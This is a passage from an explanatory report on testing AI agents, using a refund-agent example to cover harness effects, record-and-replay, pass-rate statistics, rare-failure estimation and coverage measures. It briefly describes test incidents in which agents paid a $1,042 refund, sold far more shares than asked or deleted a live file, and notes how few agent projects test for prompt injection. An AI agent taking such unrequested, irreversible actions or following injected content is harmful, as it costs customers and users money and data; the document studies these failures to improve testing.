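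If a second model plays the customer, its version and instructions matter too. A simulated customer who gives the order number in the first message tests the agent differently from one who waits for the agent to ask.

The shop can't freeze a hosted model completely, and two providers may serve the same model with different context lengths. As a check, the network suggests comparing early results with the developer's published scores and investigating any large difference.

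### One model, two scores

Suppose a team runs one model through the same puzzles twice, with a different harness each time. In the first harness, which works with any provider's models, the model solves 60% of the puzzles. In the second, which uses features the provider designed to manage its own model's context, it solves 95%. The first figure is more useful for comparing models from different providers, because all of them can run in that harness.

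If repeated runs give about the same scores, the 35-percentage-point gap comes from the harness, and each score measures the model and harness together. A company that used the model in a third harness would have no reason to expect either score.

Which parts to hold constant depends on what the test is for. The network recommends grading every model's outputs the same way, but allows more freedom in how evaluators obtain them. If the shop wants to know which of two models works better in its existing agent, it should give both the same prompt and harness. If it wants to know whether a new model could do the job at all, it should first adapt the prompt to that model, since a prompt that suits the old model may hide what the new one can do.

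Another risk is that if the shop edits its prompt until the agent passes more of its 500 cases, the final score partly reflects the editing. The network suggests using 70% to 80% of the cases for such adjustments and keeping the rest for the final score. The shop would therefore set aside 100 to 150 cases that nobody looks at while editing. The network also tells evaluators to document each change they tried, why they tried it and how it affected the results.

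### What another team needs

NIST released a draft of its voluntary guidelines, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models* (AI 800-2), on 30 January 2026 and took comments until 31 March. The guidelines cover choosing a benchmark, running it and reporting the results. The international network's July 2026 guide builds on that draft.

*Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), a response from researchers at Princeton University, discusses NIST's advice that evaluators document their settings and consider publishing the result for each test item as well as the total. The NIST draft also describes releasing transcripts as an emerging practice. DCOD's *Agents IA* (2026), an article on a French-language security site, adds that the settings include temperature and reasoning effort, and gives the example of a budget of 500,000 weighted tokens for an agent. A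 second team with twice the token budget might get a higher pass rate simply because fewer runs stopped early.

The network gives a more detailed list:

- the model version and the provider
- the commit hash, an identifier for the exact state of the test code
- the prompt templates, model settings and scoring configuration
- whether the model's safeguards were on or off
- full logs of the model's inputs and outputs and its interactions with the test environment
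- separate logs of any model that graded the answers

It also recommends labelling each log with the purpose of the run. Otherwise, someone might later count a debugging run, made while the refund tool was broken, towards the agent's pass rate.

The guide does not cover tests of agents, although the network says that many of the guide's practices apply to them. The shop therefore has to add items of its own, including the starting database, the tool versions, the date on the test's clock and the simulated customer's instructions.

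The logs are useful even if nobody repeats the run. Suppose the first team reported a pass rate of 94% and a second team gets 85%. The second team can run its own grader on the first team's stored outputs. If those outputs also score about 85%, the graders probably differ and the agents may not. The two pass rates alone wouldn't show whether the difference came from the graders or the agents. The Princeton researchers also used transcripts to find failures that final scores don't identify. They had a language model check their τ-bench transcripts against a list of constraints, and the most common violation for every model was an incorrect charge or refund.

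### Canned replies

A complete record lets another team rebuild the test, but a hosted model may still give a different reply. To test the code around the model, testers can replace the model with a mock that returns a fixed reply, such as the request for a refund of "forty dollars" in the earlier test.

Testers can mock tools too. A real payment service rarely times out when a tester needs it to, but a mock can do so on every run. The tester can then test whether the harness checks the refund records before retrying the payment. Mocking the model saves time because a real one can take many attempts to call a particular tool, as Kohl and colleagues point out. They combine mocks with traces of each model call, tool call and use of memory. Code compares the trace with the expected behaviour, and a mismatch can stop a release automatically.

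A mock returns only the replies its author thought of. If the real model sometimes writes the amount as "40 USD" and no mock does, the tests won't show whether the harness can handle that format. Chawla and Koul cite research that found tests with many mocks can be less effective at checking how components interact. Their alternative is to take the replies from a real run.

### Record and replay

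With record and replay, software saves what the model and tools return during one run and returns the same outputs when the code runs again. In Chawla and Koul's system, Chronicle, a developer marks the agent's boundaries, which are the points where it calls the model, calls a tool or chooses its next step. At each boundary, Chronicle removes secrets, then saves the input, the output and details such as the model version and sampling settings.

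In a full replay, every boundary returns its recorded output, so the run needs no model calls and tests only the code between the boundaries. In a cut-point replay, the developer chooses some boundaries to run live with new code, and Chronicle returns the recorded outputs for the rest.

Suppose the agent once mistook the number in order K1042 for the refund amount, so the refund tool paid $1,042. The shop then adds a $100 limit to the tool and replays the incident.

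| Step | Original run | Cut-point replay |
|---|---|---|
| First model call | The model requests a refund of $1,042 | Chronicle returns the recorded request |
| Refund tool | The old code pays $1,042 | The new code runs and rejects the amount |
| Second model call | The model tells the customer that the money is on its way | The model runs live and receives the rejection |

The test passes if the tool rejects the payment. A full replay couldn't test this fix, because it would return the old tool's output, "paid $1,042", without running the new code. The live tool should use a test copy of the payment system, since a faulty fix could otherwise send the money again.

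### Six recorded failures

Chawla and Koul tried Chronicle on six incidents. In one, the refund amount matched the order number instead of the price. In another, an agent sold 1,000 shares, worth about $190,000, when asked to sell about $1,000 worth. The others were an invoice in the wrong currency, an email to too many people, a payout to a substituted account and the deletion of a live file.

Each incident's test ran on three versions of the code: the faulty one, a corrected one, and one with both the correction and a harmless edit. The cut-point tests failed the faulty version and passed the other two in all six incidents. A comparison method that took every output from the record failed all three versions each time, because it never ran the tool. Full replays gave identical results in 20 repetitions.

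Those results show that the mechanism works, but they are weak evidence about real agents. Chawla and Koul wrote the incidents, corrections and tests together, and each agent had only three steps. In all six, a simple program with fixed behaviour stood in for the model. The 20 identical replays therefore confirm that Chronicle returns what it has stored, and the second model call in each cut-point test was not subject to a real model's varying replies. The only real model in the study was the small Qwen3.5 4B, which they used to check that recording doesn't noticeably slow an agent down.

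They also made 192 small changes to the corrected tools, such as replacing "more than" with "at least", to see how many the tests would catch. The tests caught 51. Another 110 had no effect on the recorded input, so no test built from these recordings could have caught them. With the remaining 31, the tools still blocked the unsafe action, and only details that the tests were designed to ignore, such as a status label, changed.

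The 110 undetectable changes show how little one recording covers. If someone later raised the shop's limit from $100 to $1,000 by mistake, the tool would still reject $1,042 and the replay would pass. The shop would need its boundary cases at $100.00 and $100.01 to catch the error.

### Where the record runs out

Replay shows whether new code handles the recorded model output correctly, but not what a different model, or the same model with different instructions, would have written. If the shop adds "never refund more than the purchase price" to the prompt and replays the K1042 incident, Chronicle still returns the old request for $1,042, so the shop has to run the model live to test the new instruction.

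A new version of the agent may take an action that the recorded run didn't contain. Suppose the original agent looked up the kettle order and paid at once, and the customer replied, "Thanks." The new version first asks whether the kettle is faulty. The recording has no answer to that question, and "Thanks" makes no sense as a reply. The new version may also look up a second order, but the recording contains only the result of the first lookup.

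Chronicle can detect the second lookup. It returns a tool's recorded outputs in order, one per call, and stops with an error if the number of calls differs from the record. The error means that the recording no longer fits the new version, which may still be behaving correctly, so a tester has to judge whether the extra lookup was sensible.

Chawla and Koul acknowledge that the check misses a change in the order of calls if the number of calls to each tool stays the same. Because Chronicle finds outputs by name and count, a call with a changed argument could also receive the old answer. If new code looked up order K1043 by mistake, it could get K1042's record back, and the test might pass. The developer can reduce this risk by also checking the arguments of each call.

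Chronicle also can't control anything the developer forgot to mark, so an unmarked call to the payment service would run live during a replay. A tool that reads the current date on its own could behave differently from day to day, even with the same recorded input, so the shop still has to freeze the clock.

When the new version departs from the record, the shop can continue the conversation with a simulated customer and a test database. This is a new live run, so its outcome may vary. If the new behaviour is correct, the shop can record it and use it to test later changes to the code.

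Replaying is fast enough to do after every code change. One pass through all six of Chawla and Koul's incidents took 3.6 milliseconds because it didn't have to wait for a real model.

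## What repeated runs can and cannot establish

Suppose the refund agent wrongly refunds a kettle bought 45 days ago in 20% of its runs. The shop fixes the seed, uses a deterministic server and freezes everything else, and the agent correctly transfers the request. It will do so on every repeat, because each repeat is the same run. A thousand passes provide no more evidence about the error rate than the first pass did, and the shop had an 80% chance of choosing a seed that gives a pass.

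Fixing the seed makes a verdict repeatable, but doesn't ensure that it reflects what customers will typically get. To measure how often the agent makes the mistake, the shop needs runs with many different seeds. If it records the seeds, another team with the same setup can still repeat each run exactly.

A temperature of zero causes the same problem. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five small open models on 313 harmful requests. At temperature zero, with one reply per request, Llama 3.1 8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. At temperature 1, with 10,000 replies per request, it gave at least one harmful reply to 74% of them. Harmful replies may still have been rare, since one in 10,000 was enough for a request to count. Grading errors may also have raised the figure. A grader that wrongly flagged one in 5,000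 harmless replies would flag at least one in 86% of sets of 10,000. Even so, a single reply at temperature zero is clearly a poor guide to what a model might write.

Temperature can change the average result too. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding agents on the 500 problems of SWE-bench Verified. With the same harness, the model DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of the problems at a temperature of 1 and 20.4% at 0. Another model, Devstral 2, did about equally well at 0.2 and 0. The shop should therefore test its agent at the temperature it uses with customers.

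Identical scores from separate runs don't show that an agent is deterministic. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that a grader can give the same score to very different trajectories, in which case the steady scores show only that the grader is stable.

### A confidence interval for a pass rate

If the shop runs one case 100 times with different seeds and 90 runs pass, the true pass rate is probably near 90%, but could be a few points higher or lower. A 95% confidence interval gives a range for it. If many teams repeated the experiment and each calculated its own interval, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. Wilson's formula, from 1927, works well even with small samples:

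(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed pass rate, n is the number of runs, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For 90 passes in 100 runs, the interval is 82.6% to 94.5%. Halving its width takes about four times as many runs.

The formula assumes that the true rate stays the same and that the runs are independent. Runs that use the same seed are not independent.

### These cases or cases like them

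In the earlier example, the shop ran 20 cases ten times each, and 188 of the 200 runs passed. Suppose 18 of the cases passed every time and the other two each passed four times out of ten. A standard formula applied to 200 runs gives a margin of about 3.3 percentage points either way. That margin is wrong for both questions the shop might ask.

If it wants to know how often the agent passes these 20 cases, only the variation between runs of the same case matters, and the margin is about 2 points. If it wants to know how the agent would do on similar requests, the choice of cases matters as well. For m cases with r runs each, the variance of the pass rate is then

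B/m + W/(m × r)

where B is the variance of the true pass rates between cases, and W is the average variance between runs of one case. Here B is about 0.031 and W about 0.027, which gives a margin of about 8.1 points. Running each case 1,000 times would reduce that only to 7.8 points, while using four times as many cases would halve it. These figures are rough for such a small suite, and they assume that the shop drew its cases at random from the requests it wants to know about.

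*Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) ran each combination of tools it compared 52 times on a single coding task, an extreme example of many runs on few cases. The runs show in detail how much results vary on that task, but they can't be used to estimate B, the variation between tasks, because that requires at least two tasks.

NIST's report AI 800-3, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, February 2026), makes the same distinction. It calls performance on a fixed set of questions "benchmark accuracy" and performance on all similar questions "generalized accuracy". Keller and colleagues tested 22 models on GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning) and Global-MMLU Lite (questions in several languages). According to NIST's summary of the work, *New Report*, some pairs of models may differ significantly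 in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. A buyer could then tell which model did better on the test, but not which would do better on similar questions.

Keller and colleagues recommend analysing such results with generalized linear mixed models. These treat the questions as a sample from a larger population and estimate the difficulty of each one together with the ability of each language model. In a simple version, the probability p of a correct answer follows

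log(p / (1 − p)) = ability − difficulty

The mixed models gave about the same generalized accuracy as simple averages but narrower confidence intervals. They rely on more assumptions about the data, some of which an evaluator can check. Their estimates of question difficulty can also reveal problems with a benchmark. On GPQA-Diamond, the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how difficult the questions were for the AI models.

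The method can also separate the two kinds of variation. A set of models averaged about 83% on two tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, one with word problems about small tables and the other on whether arguments were logically valid. On the table problems, results were more consistent for each question but varied more between questions. *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* argues that a team can target failures on a fixed set of tasks, but not failures that appear on different tasks each time. In the shop's example, all 12 failures came from two cases, so the shop could send requests of those two kinds straight to staff.

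### All k runs or at least one

If an agent has a 90% pass rate on a request, the chance that it handles that request correctly eight times in a row is 0.9⁸, or about 43%. Testers call the chance that all k runs succeed pass^k. They use pass@k for the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds. For this agent and eight runs, that is 1 − 0.1⁸, or 99.999999%.

Pass@k, which came into use with tests of code generation, suits a task where someone can check several attempts and keep a good one, such as writing code that has to pass tests. Pass^k, which τ-bench introduced, suits the refund agent better, because each mistaken payment goes to a real customer and a later correct run won't recover the money. Pass@k also describes the position of an attacker who can keep trying, because the chance of at least one success rises with the number of attempts.

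To estimate both from m runs of a case with c successes, testers count the possible groups of k runs:

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(m, k)

pass@k = 1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With nine successes in ten runs, pass^5 is 126/252, or 50%. Raising the observed 90% to the fifth power gives 59%, but for a single case this shortcut overestimates pass^5 on average.

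For a whole suite, testers calculate the measure for each case and then average the values. Results from Bjarnason and colleagues show that raising the suite's overall pass rate to a power instead can give a badly wrong figure.

| Model and harness | pass@1 | pass@5 | pass^5 | pass@1 to the fifth power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devstral 2 with nano-agent | 63.5% | 76.2% | 49.1% | 10.3% |
| DeepSWE-preview with R2E-Gym | 34.4% | 52.9% | 15.5% | 0.5% |

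Like the earlier formula for repeated attacks, the shortcut fails because the problems differ in difficulty. Devstral 2 solved some almost every time and others almost never.

### How much whole-suite scores vary

Bjarnason and colleagues tested three models with two harnesses at two temperatures, ten times each, for 60,000 task attempts in total. For each of the 12 combinations, the best and worst of the ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. At temperature zero, Qwen3-32B with one harness scored between 19.8% and 25.2%, with an average of 22.3%. A developer who published only the best of those ten scores would overstate the model's performance by about three percentage points.

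Small differences early in a run can decide the result. In one pair of runs on a problem in the web framework Django, the model's first 93 tokens were identical. It then planned to search for a particular class in one run and to check the source code in the other. The first plan led it to search a single file and insert its fix in the wrong place, while the second led it to search the whole directory and fix the problem correctly.

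The number of repeats needed to detect a real difference δ between two agents is about

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / δ²

where σ is the standard deviation of the suite's score from run to run. The two constants correspond to a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size. The typical σ in the study was 1.5 points. Detecting a gain of two points therefore takes nine runs of the suite for each agent, or 4,500 attempts at a problem, and a gain of one point takes 36. Larger gains need far fewer: two runs per agent are enough for five points. These numbers apply only to the same 500 problems, since the formula leaves out the variation between cases. Comparing results problem by problem, as McNemar's test does, can make better use of the same runs.

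### How consistent current agents are

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measured consistency in 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used the 26 τ-bench airline tasks with no known errors and 165 tasks from GAIA, which require web browsing and work with files. Each agent attempted each task five times, at temperature zero where the model allowed it. If p is the share of successful attempts at a task, the consistency score for that task is

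(2p − 1)²

A task scores 1 for consistency if all five attempts succeed or all five fail, 0.36 if they split four to one, and 0.04 if they split three to two. An agent that failed every attempt would also score 1, so the score is useful only alongside accuracy. With only five attempts per task, an agent with a 50% chance of success on every task would average 0.2 rather than 0.

Outcome consistency was low for all 15 models. The agents tended to choose similar kinds of action on each attempt, but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models can find more ways to approach a task. Overall reliability, which also covers robustness to changes and how well an agent predicts its own failures, improved only slightly over the two years. The gains were moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA.

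The study tests each of its two benchmarks with only one harness, so another harness could give different results. In τ-bench, a second model plays the customer, and its messages may cause some of the inconsistency. Readers also found a mistake in the consistency calculation in an earlier version, so figures quoted from that version need checking.

Scores on longer office tasks can vary even more between runs. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, a Qwen model scored 0.80 on one attempt at an expense claim and 0.10 on another. A Gemini model scored 0.10 twice and then 0.70. The model Doubao scored 0.10 all three times, which suggests a persistent fault, although three attempts can't rule out an occasional success.

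### Pass, fail or inconclusive

A team that needs a release decision has to turn an uncertain pass rate into a verdict. *AgentAssay*, a technical report from March 2026 by one independent researcher, compares the confidence interval with a required pass rate. The agent passes if the whole interval is at or above the requirement, and fails if the whole interval is below it. Otherwise the verdict is inconclusive. If the shop requires 85%, Wilson's formula gives these verdicts:

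| Runs | Passes | 95% interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 45 (90%) | 78.6% to 95.7% | Inconclusive |
| 100 | 90 (90%) | 82.6% to 94.5% | Inconclusive |
| 200 | 180 (90%) | 85.1% to 93.4% | Pass |
| 200 | 156 (78%) | 71.8% to 83.2% | Fail |

The shop should decide in advance whether an inconclusive result blocks a release or leads to more runs.

A suite with many cases also needs a correction for false alarms, since a few cases will look bad by chance. *AgentAssay* uses the Holm–Bonferroni method, which sorts the cases by p-value and applies stricter limits to the smallest ones. With 50 cases, the smallest p-value must be at most 0.05/50 = 0.001 for its case to count as a failure. The next must be at most 0.05/49, and so on until one exceeds its limit.

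Repeated runs can be expensive. *AgentAssay* estimates that a single check of a complex agent, with 100 runs of each of 50 cases at $5 to $15 per run, would cost $25,000 to $75,000.

### Stopping when the evidence is sufficient

An ordinary confidence interval assumes that the tester fixed the number of runs beforehand. To save money, a tester might instead check the results after every few runs and stop as soon as the interval lies entirely above or below the requirement. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that the interval may lose its guarantee when the data are used to decide when to stop. Each extra look raises the chance of a misleading result. With ten evenly spaced looks, a test with a nominal 5% false-alarm rate gives a false alarm about 19% of the time.

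Sequential tests allow for this. The best known is the sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald published in 1945 and *AgentAssay* applies to agents. Suppose the shop wants to distinguish a pass rate of 90% from one of 80%. It accepts a 5% risk of failing an agent whose true pass rate is 90% and a 10% risk of passing one whose true pass rate is 80%.

1. The score starts at zero.
2. Each passing run adds log(0.8/0.9), which is −0.118.
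3. Each failing run adds log(0.2/0.1), which is 0.693.
4. The agent passes if the score falls to −2.25 and fails if it rises to 2.89. Between those limits, testing continues.

Twenty passing runs in a row are enough for an overall pass, and five failing runs in a row for an overall fail. Each failing run takes about six passing runs to offset. If the true pass rate is 90% or 80%, the test takes about 54 runs on average, compared with about 100 for a fixed-size test with the same risks of error. If the true pass rate is about 85%, the test averages about 80 runs.

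*AgentAssay* gives 52 and 34 runs for this example, but its own formulas give about 54 for both. Its abstract reports that sequential testing cut the number of runs by 78% in experiments that covered five models and 7,605 runs and cost $227. It also claims savings of 100% from analysing recorded runs, but recordings of the old version can't show how a new version would behave. The report has a single author, and the error in the example is a reason to check its other figures.

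A confidence sequence is more flexible because it lets the tester stop at any time. It gives an interval after each run, with a 95% chance that all the intervals contain the true rate. These intervals have to be wider than ordinary ones. *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a confidence sequence to keep sampling a model's answers until the interval for the error rate lies entirely above or below an allowed limit. A simpler option is to check the results at five planned points and use a 99% interval each time, which is about 30% wider than a 95% interval.

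Testers who only want a precise estimate can stop when the interval is narrow enough. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) does this with Bayesian statistics, which combine the results with a prior estimate and let testers stop at any point. The method requires the cases to come in random order and the model to stay the same during the test. If the shop ran all its easy kettle refunds first, the test could stop before reaching the disputed ones.

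### The limit set by zero failures

A suite with no failures still leaves room for a failure rate above zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that would still produce a clean result 5% of the time satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For large n, this gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

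| Clean runs | Failure rate still possible at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001%, or one in a million |

If the agent handles 10,000 requests a month, 300 clean runs are compatible with up to about 100 failures a month. A single failure in the 300 runs would raise the upper limit from 1% to about 1.6%.

The limit applies only to what the shop sampled. If it ran one kettle request 300 times, the 1% applies to that request. If it ran 300 different requests drawn at random from its real ones, the 1% applies to the average over all of them, and a rare type of request could still fail every time. The rule assumes that later requests resemble those tested and that the grader catches every failure. A grader that misses one failure in ten raises the limit from 3/n to about 3.3/n.

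At five cents a run, 3 million runs would cost $150,000, and the shop would have to repeat them each time it changed models. If the refund tool's code enforces a limit, ordinary tests of that code are far cheaper and establish more.

### Estimating failures too rare to observe

Angell and colleagues estimate rare failures with importance sampling, which makes the failures common and then corrects for having done so. They alter the model's internal activations so that it gives harmful answers more often, and draw replies from the altered model. They then weight each harmful reply by how likely the original model is to write it:

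estimated rate = (1/k) × Σ h(x) × P_original(x) / P_altered(x)

The sum runs over k replies x, and h(x) is 1 if the reply is harmful and 0 otherwise. For example, if half of the altered model's replies are harmful, and the original model is 5,000 times less likely to write each of those, the original model's estimated rate of harmful replies is 0.5/5,000, or one in 10,000.

The estimates matched those from ordinary sampling with a tenth to a twentieth as many replies, and 500 replies were enough to estimate rates of around one in 10,000. The comparison used 10,000 ordinary replies per request, so it can't confirm estimates for much rarer failures. The method also needs access to the model's internals, which the shop doesn't have if it uses a hosted model. The altered model must be able to produce every harmful reply that the original can, and if it rarely produces some of them, the estimate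 can be too low in practice. Harmless rewording of a request sometimes changed the estimated rate by several orders of magnitude, so an estimate for one wording is a poor guide to the failure rate for the next customer's wording.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, instead predict how bad the worst of many future requests will be:

1. They measure the probability p that each of 100 to 1,000 test requests produces the unwanted behaviour.
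2. They convert each probability to a score, −log(−log p).
3. They take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line between each score and the logarithm of the share of requests that score at least as high.
4. They extend the line to a much smaller share, such as one request in 90,000.

They tried this on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both. The forecasts, which covered 10,000 to 90,000 requests, came within a factor of ten of the true worst-case probability 72% of the time. Their average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50, so some misses must have been very large. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

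The forecasts assume that future requests come from the same distribution as the test requests. This was true in the experiment because one model generated both sets from the same instruction. The line also depends on only ten points, so a different sample of test requests can change it considerably. In most of the experiments, Jones and colleagues measured the probability of a specific harmful sentence or keyword. This takes less computation than sampling whole replies, but it only approximates the risk that a model will give useful instructions.

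*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) fine-tunes the model, instead of changing the forecasting method, to make forecasts of the model's highest risk scores more accurate. A developer who relied on those forecasts would have to release the fine-tuned model, because the forecasts don't apply to the original.

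## How much of a system a test suite exercises

If the shop's suite contains no gift-card purchases, repeated runs won't reveal a fault that affects only those purchases. Software engineers use coverage measures to look for such gaps.

### Lines, branches and deliberate faults

Line coverage is the share of a program's lines that run at least once during the tests. Branch coverage is the share of decision outcomes that occur, counting the "yes" and "no" of each decision separately. Suppose the shop's refund tool contains this check:

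1. Set the decision to "refund".
2. If the amount is more than $100,
3. set the decision to "transfer".
4. If more than 30 days have passed,
5. set the decision to "transfer".
6. Return the decision.

A single test with a $400 request after 45 days runs all six lines, so line coverage is 100%. Branch coverage is only 50%, because both decisions come out "yes". Adding a second test with a $40 request after ten days brings branch coverage to 100%.

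Neither figure depends on whether the tests check the answer. Mutation testing does depend on that. A program makes small deliberate faults in the code, one at a time, and reruns the suite on each faulty copy. The mutation score is the share of these faults that make at least one test fail. The 192 small changes that Chawla and Koul made to their corrected tools were faults of this kind. Here are five for the refund check:

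| Deliberate fault | Do the two tests detect it? |
|---|---|
| Line 2: "more than" becomes "less than" | Yes, the $40 request ends in a transfer |
| Line 4: "more than" becomes "less than" | Yes, the $40 request ends in a transfer |
| Line 2: "more than $100" becomes "at least $100" | No |
| Line 4: "more than 30" becomes "at least 30" | No |
| Line 2: $100 becomes $101 | No |

The mutation score is 40%, even though line and branch coverage are both 100%. Adding two boundary cases raises the mutation score to 100%. A test of $100.00 on day 30 detects both "at least" faults, and a test of $100.01 on day 10 detects the remaining fault.

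### Why code coverage leaves out the model

These measures suit the harness and the tools, where a programmer wrote each decision as code. A model's decisions depend on numbers it learned in training, and much the same code multiplies those numbers whether the customer asks for $40 or $400. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) found that for most of the systems it tested, one randomly chosen input ran 100% of the code.

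"DeepXplore: Automated Whitebox Testing of Deep Learning Systems" proposed measuring neuron coverage instead of code coverage. A neural network, the kind of program inside a language model, passes numbers through layers of computing units called neurons. Neuron coverage is the share of neurons whose output exceeds a chosen threshold on at least one test input. In the paper's experiments, an input that ran all of a network's code usually covered less than 10% of its neurons.

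Neuron coverage, the share of neurons that a test suite activates above a set threshold, depends heavily on that threshold. *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with six neurons in which the same input covers 67% of the neurons at a threshold of 0 and 17% at 0.75.

Pei and colleagues used neuron coverage to generate tests. Their program altered an input step by step to activate neurons that earlier tests had not, and to make several models for the same task give different outputs, since at least one of them must then be wrong. In one test, a self-driving model steered correctly on an image of a road but turned into the guardrail on a slightly darker version.

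In 2019, *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* argued that such faults probably came from the search for difficult inputs, not from the high coverage. Harel-Canada and colleagues tested this by adding higher neuron coverage as an extra goal to two standard attacks on image and driving models. They generated 2,095 test suites and made 64 comparisons. Higher coverage correlated strongly and positively with finding errors in only two comparisons, and negatively in 33. Raising coverage also tended to make the images less natural. They stress that these are correlations and don't call neuron coverage useless, but they warn against generating tests to maximise it.

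The evidence for language models is newer and also mostly negative. Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Antidote or Placebo?*, tested several versions of neuron coverage on old models such as BERT, GPT-2 and LLaMA. Inputs that caused errors added only 0.32% more coverage than inputs with random noise, so most of the increase came from the inputs being new. In most configurations, the measures did track how varied a suite was, so a team could use them to compare the variety of two suites, but not to judge which would find more errors. According to *RACC* (2026), the computation also becomes impractical for large language models. The shop couldn't use neuron coverage on a hosted model anyway, because it has no access to the neurons.

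### Proposed measures for agents

Researchers have since proposed measures based on what an agent does. The simplest is tool coverage, the number of tools the agent called during the tests divided by the number available. An agent that calls three of its ten tools has a coverage of 30%. *AgentAssay* combines tool coverage with measures of paths, states, boundaries and models. It acknowledges that tool coverage counts one trivial call to a tool as much as many varied ones. The refund agent would reach 100% with one lookup, one refund and one transfer.

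Counting sequences of tool calls is more demanding, but there are too many to cover. With ten tools and up to five calls, there are 111,110 possible sequences, and most make no sense. *Testing Agentic Workflows with Structural Coverage Criteria* (2026) proposes a smaller target for systems in which several agents work together. It represents the agents and tools as a graph and counts four things: the reachable agents, the tools each may use, the tools each must not use, and the routes by which one agent hands work to another. Including the forbidden tools is useful because ordinary requests might never lead an agent to try them.

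Other measures start from written instructions. *Skill Coverage* (2026) treats an agent's instructions as a list of constraints, each with a condition and an expected behaviour. A model whose labels have been checked against human ones reads the recorded runs and labels which constraints they exercised. By this measure, the shop's 30-day rule would count as untested if no customer in the suite asked for a refund after day 30. In *Prompt Coverage Adequacy*, Tambon and Chenouard (2026) measure how well tests of a generated program cover the requirements in the prompt that produced it. They report that using this measure to guide test generation found over 30% more faults than using code coverage. That result is for generated programs, so it may not carry over to an agent's conversations.

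The shop could also group last month's requests by payment method, language, earlier refunds and so on, and look for groups with no test case. This would reveal that the tests leave out gift cards, but only if someone had thought to group by payment method.

Huo and colleagues write that agent testing has no widely accepted standard for how much coverage is enough. Teams set their own standards, which makes their results hard to compare. Because agents' behavior varies from run to run, testing a situation once may not be enough.

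### The code that handles model replies

Code coverage is still a useful measure for the harness, and coverage in current agents is poor. *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests* examined the existing tests of ten widely used open-source agents, including the general-purpose assistant OpenClaw and the coding agent Aider. A program traced where each model's output went and marked all the harness code that depended on it. On average, this code made up 22% of the lines but 32% of the branches.

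| Code that depends on model output | Line coverage | Branch coverage | Mutation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi Code (highest) | 92.83% | 83.09% | 70.94% |
| OpenClaw | 56.73% | 50.55% | 53.18% |
| RD-Agent (lowest) | 5.39% | 6.73% | 3.58% |
| Average of all ten | 44.27% | 41.18% | 33.60% |

About 38% of the deliberate faults were in code that no test ran. Another 26% were in code that the tests ran without failing, so higher line coverage alone would not have exposed them.

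The researchers also classified 700 decisions in this code by hand. The tests fully covered 25.57% of the decisions, meaning they produced every outcome, and missed 49.86% entirely. Full coverage was most common for decisions about tool calls (38%), probably because a tool call has a fixed format that a tester can easily vary. It was less common for decisions about recovering from errors (18%) and coordinating the agent's work (14%), which a tester can reach only by recreating everything that led up to them. Kimi Code's developers had written reusable helpers that imitate whole exchanges with a model, which may explain its high figures.

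The researchers then built HarnessTester, in which a language model writes tests for the uncovered code. HarnessTester instructs the model to respect what each component expects from the others and lets it look up definitions in the code. After two hours per project, line coverage of the code that depends on model output had risen by an average of 25.84 percentage points.

To see whether these tests find real faults, the researchers collected 250 past faults that the agents' own tests had missed. They specified which function or class HarnessTester should test, but not what was wrong with it. Its tests exposed 43 of the faults, compared with two for the best existing tools, and missed the other 207.

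On recent versions of the agents, with 100 functions per codebase, the generated tests exposed 122 faults. Of these, 88 were previously unknown, and developers had confirmed 69 by the time the study came out. One fault was in Browser Use, an agent that operates a web browser. It removes passwords from its saved history but missed those in a list inside another list. People had to inspect every failing test to separate real faults from mistakes in the tests, and the 122 include only the failures they judged to be real faults.

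### What 157 projects test for

*A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps* (Dai, Openja and colleagues, 2026) examined which kinds of tests developers write for 157 open-source agents, each with at least 100 stars (users' bookmarks) on GitHub in May 2026. A project could count in more than one category.

| Kind of test | Projects | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 137 (87.3%) | Old working environments get deleted |
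| Security or safety | 95 (60.5%) | The agent can't open a prohibited website |
| Evaluation, benchmark or attack scenarios | 78 (49.7%) | The agent chooses the expected tools |
| Prompt injection and other adversarial tests | 8 (5.1%) | The agent rejects a file path containing hidden characters |

In some projects, a web page or file from a stranger could influence what the agent did next. Of these projects, 97.8% had no prompt-injection or other adversarial tests.

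The 5.1% depends on how Dai and colleagues divided the categories, because the third row also includes some adversarial prompts and attack scenarios. They used automated search and language models to find candidate files, then checked these by hand, so they may have missed some tests. They also didn't measure how often independent reviewers would assign the same labels.

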